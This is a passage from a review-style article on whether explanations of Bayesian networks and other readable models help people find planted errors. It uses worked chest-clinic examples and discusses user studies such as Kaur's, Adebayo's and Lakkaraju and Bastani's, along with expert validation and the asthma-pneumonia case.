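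The false sentence falls outside Sevilla's definition, because the network is correct and only the explanation is wrong. It is still worth testing whether readers notice such errors when a program turns the network's arguments into prose or a language model writes the explanation. An experimenter could change one step in a written argument and ask readers to mark the step that doesn't follow. Readers who see only the text would have to rely on what they know about medicine, while those who also have the scoring table could check the sentence against the −0.48 row.

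### Two tenfold errors

One wrong table entry can be much harder to find than another that is wrong by the same factor. In one version of the network, the X-ray false-alarm rate is mistyped as 0.50 instead of 0.05. In another, that rate is correct, but visitors to Asia have a 0.50 chance of tuberculosis instead of 0.05.

With the wrong false-alarm rate, the chance of an abnormal X-ray in a patient without lung cancer is 0.0104 × 0.98 + 0.9896 × 0.50 = 0.505. The value in the row for an abnormal X-ray is therefore log(0.98/0.505) = 0.66.

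The wrong tuberculosis rate raises the share of all patients with tuberculosis only from 1.04% to 1.49%, because just 1% of patients have visited Asia. The chance of an abnormal X-ray without cancer is then 0.0149 × 0.98 + 0.9851 × 0.05 = 0.0639, so the X-ray row is log(0.98/0.0639) = 2.73, almost the same as before.

For patients who have visited Asia, however, the chance of an abnormal X-ray without cancer is 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.515. Their X-ray therefore adds only log(0.98/0.515) = 0.64, so the context row for the visit must equal the difference, 0.64 − 2.73 = −2.09.

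| | Correct network | Wrong false-alarm rate | Wrong tuberculosis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray | +2.80 | +0.66 | +2.73 |
| Normal X-ray | −3.85 | −3.21 | −3.85 |
| Visit to Asia, when the X-ray is abnormal | −0.48 | −0.04 | −2.09 |
| Tuberculosis confirmed, when the X-ray is abnormal | −2.80 | −0.66 | −2.73 |
| Probability of cancer with an abnormal X-ray | 48.9% | 10.1% | 47.2% |
| The same, after a visit to Asia | 37.1% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

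A clinician has a good chance of noticing the wrong false-alarm rate. It makes an abnormal X-ray count for about as much as smoking (+0.65), although doctors order X-rays because they are more informative than that. The error also shrinks two context rows, so the clinician could spot it in several places.

The wrong tuberculosis rate visibly changes only one row. To object to −2.09, a clinician would need an opinion on how strongly a trip to Asia counts against lung cancer in someone with an abnormal X-ray. The sign is correct, and I doubt many clinicians have a firm view about the size. Yet for a patient with both findings, the error lowers the probability of cancer from 37.1% to 10.0%. At a biopsy threshold of 30%, the clinic would wrongly cancel the biopsy.

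The same error is obvious in the network itself, where the tuberculosis table now lists a 50% chance of the disease for visitors to Asia. Any chest physician would reject that figure at once. Converting the network into a scoring table for lung cancer makes the mistake harder to find, so an auditor should probably see the original tables as well. Another remedy is to print a scoring table for a second target, such as tuberculosis, where the row for a visit to Asia would be +4.19 instead of +1.61.

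Both errors would be even harder to find in Sevilla's prototype. With delta propagation, the wrong false-alarm rate changes the X-ray row only from 0.64 to 0.28, and the wrong tuberculosis rate changes the context row only from −0.21 to −0.37. Because the prototype scores an abnormal X-ray too low even when the network is correct, a physician might correctly report an error in that row of the scoring table but wrongly attribute it to the network.

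### How to run the test

A hit is a report of an error when there is one, and a false alarm is a report of an error when there is none. Hits alone are misleading, because someone who objects to every table finds every error. Some participants should therefore see a scoring table from a correct network, without knowing that it is correct.

A common way to combine the two rates is

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

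where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that participants cannot tell faulty tables from correct ones. Suppose readers of a scoring table report 70% of the errors but also object to 40% of the correct tables, while readers of a list of arguments report 50% of the errors and object to 10% of the correct ones. The scores are 0.78 and 1.28, so the second group is better at telling the two apart even though it finds fewer errors.

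Participants should also say where the error is. Someone who sees the table with the wrong tuberculosis rate and complains that the X-ray gets too many points correctly suspects an error but would send the model builder to the wrong place. Experimenters should report separately how often participants suspect an error and how often they locate it. A random guess at the location in a seven-row table is right 14% of the time.

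The hardest part is separating what the explanation contributes from what the participants already know. A chest physician may find the wrong false-alarm rate without any explanation, from seeing that the network gives a 10.1% chance of cancer to a patient with an abnormal X-ray. The experimenters therefore need a comparison group that sees the same faulty network without the scoring table. This group should have the network's graph and probability tables if the claim is that a scoring table improves on them, or just the predictions if the claim is only that it improves on bare predictions.

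The experimenters could also replace the diseases with invented ones, as Lage and colleagues did with their aliens, and give everyone the same sheet of correct facts. Everyone would then start with the same knowledge, so any difference between the groups would have to come from the format. But the experimenters would learn little from this version about how real physicians audit real models. Ideally, they would run both versions.

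For the number of participants, suppose that 50% of people find the error without the scoring table and the experimenters hope that 70% will find it with the table. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *p̄* is their average. For rates of 50% and 70%, the result is about 93 people per group, or 186 in total. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% would take almost 390 per group, while 20 would be enough for an improvement from 50% to 90%.

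Recruiting 186 chest physicians would be hard. The experimenters could instead ask each person to check several tables, but one person's answers tend to be alike, so four answers from one physician give less information than one answer from each of four physicians. If each person checks four faulty tables and the correlation between their answers is 0.2, the test needs 1.6 times as many answers, which takes about 38 people per group. The four errors should also be of different kinds, since a result for a wrong table entry may not apply to a missing arrow.

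### Data scientists and planted data faults

The closest experiments so far used other types of model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use two popular tools to find faults in a dataset and a model. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their work, then built these problems into a task for eleven others at a large technology company. The model used US census data from 1994 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

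Six of the eleven used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input. A GAM is the closest thing here to a scoring table, although it shows each contribution as a curve. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model. Kaur and colleagues set up six problems, four of them in the data.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
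| One type of employer entered under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed the four data problems in 11 of 44 possible cases (25%). The scoring was generous, because it counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more testing. The questions also directed participants to the right variables. For example, one question asked about the relationship between age and income, and the chart for age had a spike at 38. One participant noticed the spike and did not know the reason for it, but decided that it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it.

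Participants were nevertheless confident, on average rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. An auditor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the model properly. Readers' ratings of an explanation's clarity call for the same caution.

With so few participants, each count gives only a very imprecise estimate of the true detection rate. Four out of eleven is compatible with a rate anywhere from 11% to 69%. The study also had no group without a tool, so we can't tell whether the tools helped.

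Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the normal charts, while the others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The model was unchanged and only the explanation was wrong, so the altered charts were equivalent to a false sentence in a written explanation.

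People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, particularly if they used the GAM. But few participants in any group wrote that they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool, and rearranging the names didn't significantly change how many did. It also didn't change how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, participants would have seemed to detect the problem.

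In a later preregistered experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) compared 119 practitioners with and without interpretability tools. Those with the tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality: people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. They may stop looking once a chart seems complete. The scoring table could also make users worse at detecting errors, which is a strong reason to include a group without it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in experiments on house prices, also found that seeing inside a model can make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

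### Image classifiers with known faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the design above because it included a model without a fault. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells software for recognising animals. They looked at photographs of dogs, each shown with the predicted breed and a heat map of the parts that most affected the prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

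The faults included wrong labels in the training data and a learned reliance on the background instead of the animal. The table gives the median ratings for three ways of making the heat map.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because it got the breeds wrong, not because of the heat maps. They rejected a model with scrambled internal weights, and one applied to breeds it had not learned, for the same reason.

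The model that relied on the background is the more relevant test of scrutability, because the fault was in how it reached its predictions. Most participants noticed that the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they were unsure what to conclude from this. Their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model.

The wrong false-alarm rate in the chest clinic poses the same problem as the mislabelled training data. If a physician sees the 10.1% next to the scoring table, the number alone may reveal the error, and the experiment would not show whether the table had helped. To avoid this, participants could check the table before they see any patient's result.

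In their next study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted irrelevant signals in the training images, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of one age group. To check whether each model had learned the fault, they added the tag to images that the model had not assigned to the tagged group and counted how many switched to that group. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% switched and as clean if fewer than 10% did. The equivalent check for a Bayesian network is to run the correct and faulty versions on the same patients and record how much the probabilities differ.

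The 200 participants rated models for recognising dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that the models might rely on irrelevant signals and did not tell the other. Participants saw either a heat map, a score for how much each of several named concepts mattered, a list of the most influential training images, or only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

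| Explanation | Not told: clean | Not told: faulty | Told: clean | Told: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been told about the signals, because none led them to reject the faulty model. This seems slightly too harsh, since the heat maps and concept scores seem to have raised some doubt. People who saw them gave a clean model a median rating of 4 and a faulty one a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from using the model.

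People who saw influential training images rated both the faulty model and the clean model at 3, while people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model at 4. Those who saw the images had become more doubtful about models in general and could not tell the two apart. Without the clean model for comparison, their lower rating of the faulty model would have suggested that the images helped.

Warning participants helped only those who saw the concept scores, and their median for the faulty model fell to 2. The scores can include the irrelevant signal by name, so a participant who knows what to look for can check it directly. In an audit, experts usually know that they are looking for errors but not which errors. Experimenters should therefore tell participants that there may be mistakes without describing them.

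The explanations can cause false alarms. In a separate analysis without participants, the heat maps often highlighted the irrelevant tag even in models that did not rely on it. An auditor who trusted such a map would report a fault that did not exist, much as a physician might with the X-ray row in Sevilla's prototype.

All these participants gave an overall rating, which does not show whether they had found the fault. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses a more specific task. A concept bottleneck model first identifies concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then bases its prediction on them. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered irrelevant to the prediction. The task closely resembles asking a physician to mark suspicious rows in a scoring table, but six sessions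 with volunteers are too few to estimate how often experts would mark the right ones.

### Explanations that leave out the fault

People can't find an error if the explanation doesn't contain it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, demonstrated this with law students and a model for bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. Race and gender were the clear choices to exclude, and most students wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

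They then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. The model was a set of if-then rules, so people could read it directly, but the researchers also wrote three simpler explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's decisions | Students who trusted the model |
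|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two preferred facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. The students' comments confirmed that they mostly based their decision on whether race and gender appeared. They were good at recognising the fault when it was visible, but the explanations hid it while agreeing with the model in at least 97% of cases.

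This is possible because the facts about a defendant are related, so a combination of other facts can stand in for race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect agreement between the explanation and the model gives no protection. In their proof, two inputs always have the same value. The model uses the input people object to and the explanation uses the other, so their outputs match in every case.

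Someone who shortens a scoring table could mislead users by accident, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did on purpose. In the network with the wrong tuberculosis rate, the error is visible only in the context row for a visit to Asia with an abnormal X-ray, and only about 0.15% of real patients have both. If the designer drops rows that rarely apply, this one will be among the first to go. The short table will still agree closely with the faulty network for nearly all patients, but no physician could find the error in it.

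As one solution, Lakkaraju and Bastani let people question the model. They gave six more students a program that could show how the model treated particular groups, such as defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the approach would suit a Bayesian network well. A physician could ask for a separate scoring table for patients who have visited Asia. In the correct network, an abnormal X-ray adds 2.32 for these patients. With the wrong tuberculosis rate, it adds only 0.64, while the table for everyone else still has 2.80. A physician who compared the two tables would have good reason to ask why an abnormal X-ray adds so much less for patients who have visited Asia.

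## What user studies of Bayesian network explanations have measured

Researchers have tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people in only a handful of studies. Most asked participants how clear or helpful they found an explanation, and one, from 2025, asked questions with right and wrong answers. None of the researchers planted an error in a network or asked anyone to work out a probability by hand. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about scrutability and simulability, and they provide no evidence about accuracy.

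### Asking people what they understood

*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) compared four explanation methods in a study of 20 people from different professions, eight of whom had never heard of Bayesian networks. The researchers wanted to improve explanations for doctors but used a murder case so that participants wouldn't need medical knowledge. Butz (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, adds that medical staff were hard to recruit during the pandemic.

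Each participant played the lead detective investigating the death of a man called Mark. His body had stab wounds, and a woman at the scene had testified that she had a knife. The detective's assistants handed over several sets of notes, all based on the same network. One set was the plain network, and the others were a tree of arguments, a set of scenarios, an early version of Kyrimi's three-level explanation, and a description in words of the most probable combination of facts. Participants wrote or said how they interpreted each set. Two researchers independently sorted the answers by whether the participant had reached a conclusion and whether the participant had doubts about it.

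Surprisingly, 11 people said the plain network gave them the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios and three for the description in words. The scenarios left the fewest doubts, with 12 people confident in their conclusion, but the murder case probably helped the scenarios because it came from earlier work on that method. Thirteen people could not draw any conclusion from the three-level explanation.

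Butz and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured perceived rather than actual understanding, so someone who confidently reached the wrong conclusion would count as a success. The longer report on this research, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also surveyed people about their perceived understanding. If anything, the study bears on simulability, because someone who can't say what an explanation means probably can't replicate the reasoning.

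Sevilla and colleagues used the chest-clinic network to compare factor arguments with two alternatives. One stated how much the target's probability had changed and showed pictures of the network before and after. The other was Kyrimi's incremental explanation. The researchers recruited 25 people from their professional contacts in computer science and engineering, only two of whom were experienced users of Bayesian networks, and dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each participant saw two of three scenarios, rated every explanation from 1 to 5, and voted for the one that best helped them understand the reasoning.

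| | Plain statement | Factor arguments | Incremental explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | 3.63 | 3.83 | 2.93 |
| Helped me understand how and why the probabilities changed | 3.24 | 4.10 | 3.15 |
| Votes for the most helpful | 9 | 27 | 5 |

Participants clearly preferred factor arguments. Sevilla and colleagues' test treats the 41 votes as independent, although most people voted twice. But even if everyone had voted the same way both times, leaving about 20 independent votes, a share this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The difference in ease between factor arguments and the plain statement, however, could easily be due to chance.

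The participants were computing specialists, so they could judge whether the text was easy to follow but not whether a physician would accept its medical claims. Sevilla and colleagues say that domain experts should test the method on larger, real networks.

*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reports a follow-up study with 124 members of the public, recruited online. Participants read an introduction to Bayesian networks, took a five-question quiz, and then saw one of two cases from a car insurance network. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, the driver's medical treatment had cost about $10,000, and the question was how badly the car was damaged. Participants rated the prediction first without an explanation and then with factor arguments.

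Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but their design can't support this because they didn't measure trust before showing the explanation and had no comparison group that didn't see it.

The quiz results are a reason to be cautious about the ratings. Only 79 of 121 people (65%) could pick out an example of a node, the term for a variable in the network. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since 22 people chose "The probability that a patient has lung cancer", which is close to a description of a node. Babakov and colleagues then removed eight people who finished too quickly and 25 who got fewer than four answers right, leaving 88. People could get the node question wrong and still pass, and the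 published scores imply that at least nine of the 88 did.

The introduction also did not cover explaining away, because the researchers thought it might be too difficult for the public, but both cases involved it. Participants who said they understood the explanation were therefore rating their understanding of a kind of reasoning they had not been taught.

### Clinicians and cases the model got right

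Of these studies, only the one by Kyrimi and colleagues involved medical experts. They showed 16 clinicians ten real trauma cases and asked about each patient's risk of coagulopathy, the bleeding disorder their network predicts. The clinicians first assessed the risk themselves, ranked the available information by importance and said what they would do next. They answered the same questions again after seeing the network's prediction, which came with an explanation for half the cases.

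The explanations mostly mentioned the findings that the clinicians considered important. In 71% of the 160 responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician had named. However, the measure did not penalize extra findings, so an explanation that listed every finding would have scored 100%.

The measure also does not account for how much weight each finding gets. Suppose the chest-clinic network has the mistyped false-alarm rate of 0.50, and the patient is a smoker with an abnormal X-ray. Kyrimi's method would still list the X-ray as the most important finding, as most physicians would. The match would be perfect, even though the network puts the chance of lung cancer at 17.7% instead of the correct 64.6%.

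The explanations made no significant difference to trust or to how useful the clinicians found the predictions. They raised the clinicians' estimates of risk for patients who had the disorder, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.048) and could be chance, since the study ran eight significance tests. No clinician changed their mind about what to do next. Kyrimi and colleagues suggest this is because trauma teams take the same standard steps whatever the prediction, and because the clinicians were very experienced.

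The study provides limited evidence about scrutability because participants had no wrong predictions to catch. Before it began, a group of clinicians had selected only cases that the model got right. An explanation that moves a clinician's estimate towards the model's is helpful in those cases but would be harmful if the model were wrong. A future trial could also include cases that the model gets wrong, and check whether explanations move estimates towards the model's only when the model is right.

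The clinicians rated 65.2% of the explanations as clear, but many found them too wordy. One asked why a haemothorax (blood in the chest) was very important at the first level but only "partially supporting" at the third. The first level concerned the bleeding disorder, while the third concerned tissue injury, which has more than two grades. "Partially" meant that the finding shifted the probabilities of some grades in the same direction as the overall change and others in the opposite direction. The clinician could not tell from the explanation whether the apparent contradiction was an error.

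### Questions with right answers

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, came closest to testing simulability. They recruited people in the UK online and randomly assigned them to see a network with a written explanation, a visual one with coloured arrows and animations, both, or neither. The four groups had about 30 people each, 124 in total. Another 55 people did not get past the first tutorial because they ran out of time, gave up or answered fewer than half of its questions correctly.

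The explanations give a finding's contribution in percentage points, given everything else known. If findings interact, the explanations also give the contribution without the others. In the chest clinic example, the explanation would be that an abnormal X-ray adds nothing to the probability of lung cancer once tuberculosis is confirmed, but would add 43 points if we didn't know about the tuberculosis. This describes explaining away directly, and more clearly than the other methods do.

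Participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions about two small networks. One network was about an invented skin condition that people might catch at a beach or from a sunscreen. Thirteen of the questions were controls that people could answer without an explanation. The other four types would look like this for the chest clinic:

| What the question tests | Number of questions | Equivalent for the chest clinic |
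|---|---|---|
| Effect of a finding | 11 | Which of these findings would most increase the probability of lung cancer? |
| Interaction between findings | 7 | If we didn't know about the tuberculosis, how much would an abnormal X-ray increase the probability of lung cancer? |
| Effect of a path | 6 | How much does bronchitis increase the probability of dyspnoea by way of smoking and lung cancer? |
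| Effect of a path, with a further inference | 3 | If we now learned something new about the patient, would lung cancer become more or less likely? |

To prevent participants from answering correctly by common sense alone, the researchers made two versions of each network with different correct answers. In one version of the beach network, sunscreen affects the skin condition mostly by a direct path, and in the other mostly by the path through the beach. The overall probabilities are similar in both versions.

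All three groups given explanations did significantly better than the group given none on questions about findings, interactions and paths. Text and visuals together worked better than text alone for questions about paths, and better than visuals alone for questions about the effect of a finding.

This is much better evidence than a rating, because participants could answer incorrectly. But for many of the questions, the answer was in the explanation. One question asked how much a finding would increase a probability, and the correct answer, "greatly increase", was almost word for word in the text. The group without an explanation could not inspect the probability tables or add findings to see what happened, as users of ordinary Bayesian network software can. Part of the difference between the groups therefore arose because one group could read answers that the other had to guess.

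The three questions that required a further inference are the best test of simulability, because participants had to predict how the network would respond to something new. Even then, they only had to say whether a probability would rise, fall or stay the same. Someone could answer all 40 questions correctly without being able to calculate a probability.

The researchers didn't test scrutability, but their materials would work well for testing it. If participants read the facts for one version of a network and an explanation from the other, they would have an error to find.

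### What good ratings can hide

In one example from Sevilla and colleagues' survey, a patient has an abnormal X-ray but is not short of breath. Together, these findings raise the probability that the patient does not have bronchitis from 55.0% to 80.7%.

In the first step of the factor argument, the abnormal X-ray is evidence that the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. In the second, that conclusion and the absence of dyspnoea are together evidence that bronchitis is "strongly more likely" to be absent. The absence of dyspnoea alone would raise the probability of no bronchitis to 84.7%, but the abnormal X-ray lowers it to 80.7%, partly because it makes lung cancer more likely and therefore smoking, which also causes bronchitis. A reader of the argument would naturally conclude that both findings count against bronchitis.

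The incremental explanation of the same case is less misleading about bronchitis. It lists the absence of dyspnoea as the only important finding and leaves out the X-ray. However, its next level states that the probability of having neither tuberculosis nor cancer has fallen by 23.9 percentage points and that no significant finding supports the fall. The abnormal X-ray caused the fall, but the method had already dropped the X-ray for having too little effect on bronchitis.

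Participants gave the incremental explanation the lowest ratings and complained, justifiably, that they couldn't see why it disregarded some of the evidence. Readers can spot a missing finding by comparing the explanation with the list of evidence, but they can spot a finding whose effect is misstated only if they already know whether it supports or weakens the conclusion. They are therefore likely to rate an explanation down more for visible gaps than for plausible mistakes.

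An error in the network itself can be even harder to detect from the text. According to the factor argument for a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, the X-ray makes lung cancer "strongly" more likely. With the mistyped false-alarm rate, the strength of the argument falls from 2.98 to 0.67, and the probability of cancer falls from 53.3% to 10.2%, but the wording changes only from "strongly" to "moderately". Both versions are equally clear, so people should rate them the same for clarity.

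### When ratings are worth collecting

Ratings cost little to collect. Babakov and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour for roughly half an hour, so each response cost around £6. A planted-error test with enough chest physicians would cost far more, and the money would be wasted if nobody could read the explanation.

Ratings and comments are also good at finding that kind of problem. Butz and colleagues found that people did not know what the arrows, colours and percentages meant, and that one method's label "infinite" confused them. Kyrimi and colleagues found that "partially support" was unclear. Researchers can fix faults like these before they test anything harder. A low rating is more informative than a high one, because people can't use an explanation to check a model if they can't follow it, but they may still miss the errors even if they can.

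Ratings are weakest as a measure of trust, because an explanation should increase trust in a good model and reduce it in a bad one. Babakov and colleagues showed each participant one prediction from one network and asked whether the explanation increased their trust. A participant who judged the reasoning carefully could therefore give the same answer as one who was impressed by the detail. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that responses might differ if people had to rely on the predictions in a real decision.

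A rating of usefulness also depends on what the reader wants to do. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, used a questionnaire to compare explanations of what would have led to a different outcome. For someone with heartburn, one explanation might be that less stomach acid would have prevented it, and another that eating a banana instead of fried chicken would have. People preferred explanations that involved something they could change, even if it was further from the outcome in the chain of causes. That preference makes sense for a patient, but an auditor checking the probability table for dyspnoea needs to know the effect of bronchitis, its direct cause, whether or not the patient could have avoided it.

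Several of Babakov and colleagues' participants pointed out a real inconsistency between the wording and the percentages without being asked to look for any. In the car insurance case, the text described one path as "weakly" raising the probability of severe damage, while the diagram showed that probability rising from 12.8% to 55.3%. This is an increase of 2.13 in log-odds, which would count as "strongly" on the method's own scale. Both statements could be correct, because the text covered a single path and the diagram showed the effect of all the evidence. Some participants also questioned a number in the network itself, asking why "no damage" was the most likely outcome at the start when an accident seemed almost certain to cause some.

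This is the closest any of these studies came to testing scrutability, and it suggests that ordinary readers will check an explanation if they have something to check it against. But Babakov and colleagues do not report how many people noticed the mismatch, so we can't calculate a detection rate. They could have measured one by showing half the participants a version in which the words and the percentages agreed, and asking everyone whether anything looked wrong.

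## What domain experts find when they audit a model

An expert who audits a Bayesian network can check its arrows and probability tables, the simplified procedure a program made from them, and the resulting probabilities for particular cases. Each check misses faults that another would reveal.

For example, a scoring table that exactly copied the network with the mistyped X-ray false-alarm rate would get a perfect score on a replication test. But someone who read the network's probability table for the X-ray could find the mistake in a minute.

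| Fault | Reading the arrows and tables | Using the scoring table | Checking outputs on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped probability | Visible to someone who knows the true rate | Replication passes, though a row may look odd | Visible if a test case depends on that entry |
| Missing dependence between findings | Visible only to someone who thinks of the absent arrow | Replication passes, and a context row is absent | Visible for cases with that combination of findings |
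| Mistake in converting the network to points | Invisible | Replication passes, though a row may look odd | Visible on comparison with the full inference |
| Reversed arrow that leaves all probabilities the same | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Pattern that is true in the records but unsafe to act on | Visible to someone who knows how the records arose | Replication passes, though a row may look odd | Invisible, because the records confirm it |

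The clearest reason to read the graph itself is that an arrow can be reversed without changing any of the probabilities. Renooij also warns about this in *Explainable AI and the user*.

Missing arrows are hard to find even in the graph. In *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users*, Perkins, Tai and Marsh observe that the knowledge and assumptions behind most networks are often clear only to their developers. They propose recording the evidence for and against the network, along with relevant factors that the developers left out. A physician who reads this record can object to an omission without having to discover it.

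### Validating a network built from expert judgement

Modellers often build Bayesian networks because they have no data, so they cannot simply compare the predictions with what happened. They usually ask the experts who supplied the arrows and numbers whether the result looks right. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, call this test necessary but not sufficient. Experts very rarely disagree with their own judgement, so passing the test shows only that they are consistent.

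Their framework grew out of a network for predicting how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. It borrows seven kinds of validity from psychological testing and applies them to a network's structure, the categories of each variable, the probabilities and the behaviour of the whole. Several of the resulting checks are easy to carry out:

- **Structure review.** Experts compare the variables and arrows with the literature, and with existing networks on related subjects. They should also check that the categories cover every possibility. A variable with the values "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" has no place for exactly twelve.
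- **Extreme conditions.** The modeller sets part of the network to a state where everybody knows the answer. If no passengers arrive, the probability that the airport processes none must be 1.
- **Sensitivity analysis.** The modeller changes a finding or a table entry slightly and records how far the conclusion moves. Experts then judge whether the real system would be sensitive to the same things.
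- **Other experts.** One group builds the network and another reviews it. If there are too few experts for two groups, each can assess their own answers from a rival's point of view. Reviewers can also try to pick the real network out of a set of plausible altered versions.

An extreme-conditions test would catch the mistyped X-ray rate. If a patient has neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer, an abnormal X-ray is a false alarm. A physician would expect false alarms to be rare, but the faulty network gives them a probability of 50%.

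Sensitivity analysis is more useful for deciding which numbers experts should check. In the correct network, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% lowers the probability of cancer after an abnormal X-ray from 48.9% to 45.1%, while raising the tuberculosis rate among visitors to Asia from 5% to 6% lowers it only to 48.8%. For a patient who has been to Asia, however, either change lowers the probability from 37.1% to 35.0%. Experts who relied on an analysis of the typical patient would therefore skip the tuberculosis rate, even though it matters a good deal for the few patients who have been to Asia.

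Pitchforth and Mengersen illustrate their questions with the airport network but do not report the results of a full validation, so their framework is a well-argued checklist whose success rate is unknown. They also treat validation as accumulating evidence, because no single test can settle a model's validity without data.

Reviewers need a model's probabilities in a form they can judge. Renooij's slides include a question for veterinarians that corresponds to one entry in a probability table: given a pig without an infection of the mucous membranes, how likely is it to have conjunctivitis? A vet can answer that without knowing what a conditional probability is, but the answer may still be poor. Renooij's review of elicitation methods stresses that the limits of human judgement come into play whenever experts supply probabilities. The same limits apply when experts check a model's probabilities.

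### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known audit of a readable medical model began with a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

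The reason came from a less accurate model trained on the same data, which produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the project, notes that nobody needs a medical background to question this rule. The team took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Patients with asthma tended to be admitted straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

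The people who built the model noticed that the rule was odd, and the doctors worked out why it was there. Without the doctors' explanation, the team could have dismissed the rule as noise or, worse, published it as a discovery.

Testing the model's predictions could not have exposed the problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 30% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care, 6% die with it, and 95% receive it. The hospital's records then show a death rate of 7.2% among asthmatics, compared with 10.9% among all patients. A model that predicts 7.2% will be correct on any new records from the same hospital, but a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know the 30% risk of death without intensive care.

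Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They fitted a generalised additive model, the type that Kaur and colleagues later gave to data scientists, and included ten pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, so on these data readability did not reduce predictive accuracy.

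The model had 56 terms, each shown as a graph, and the asthma term again lowered the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation. The graph for heart rate suggested that the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had one between 40 and 120.

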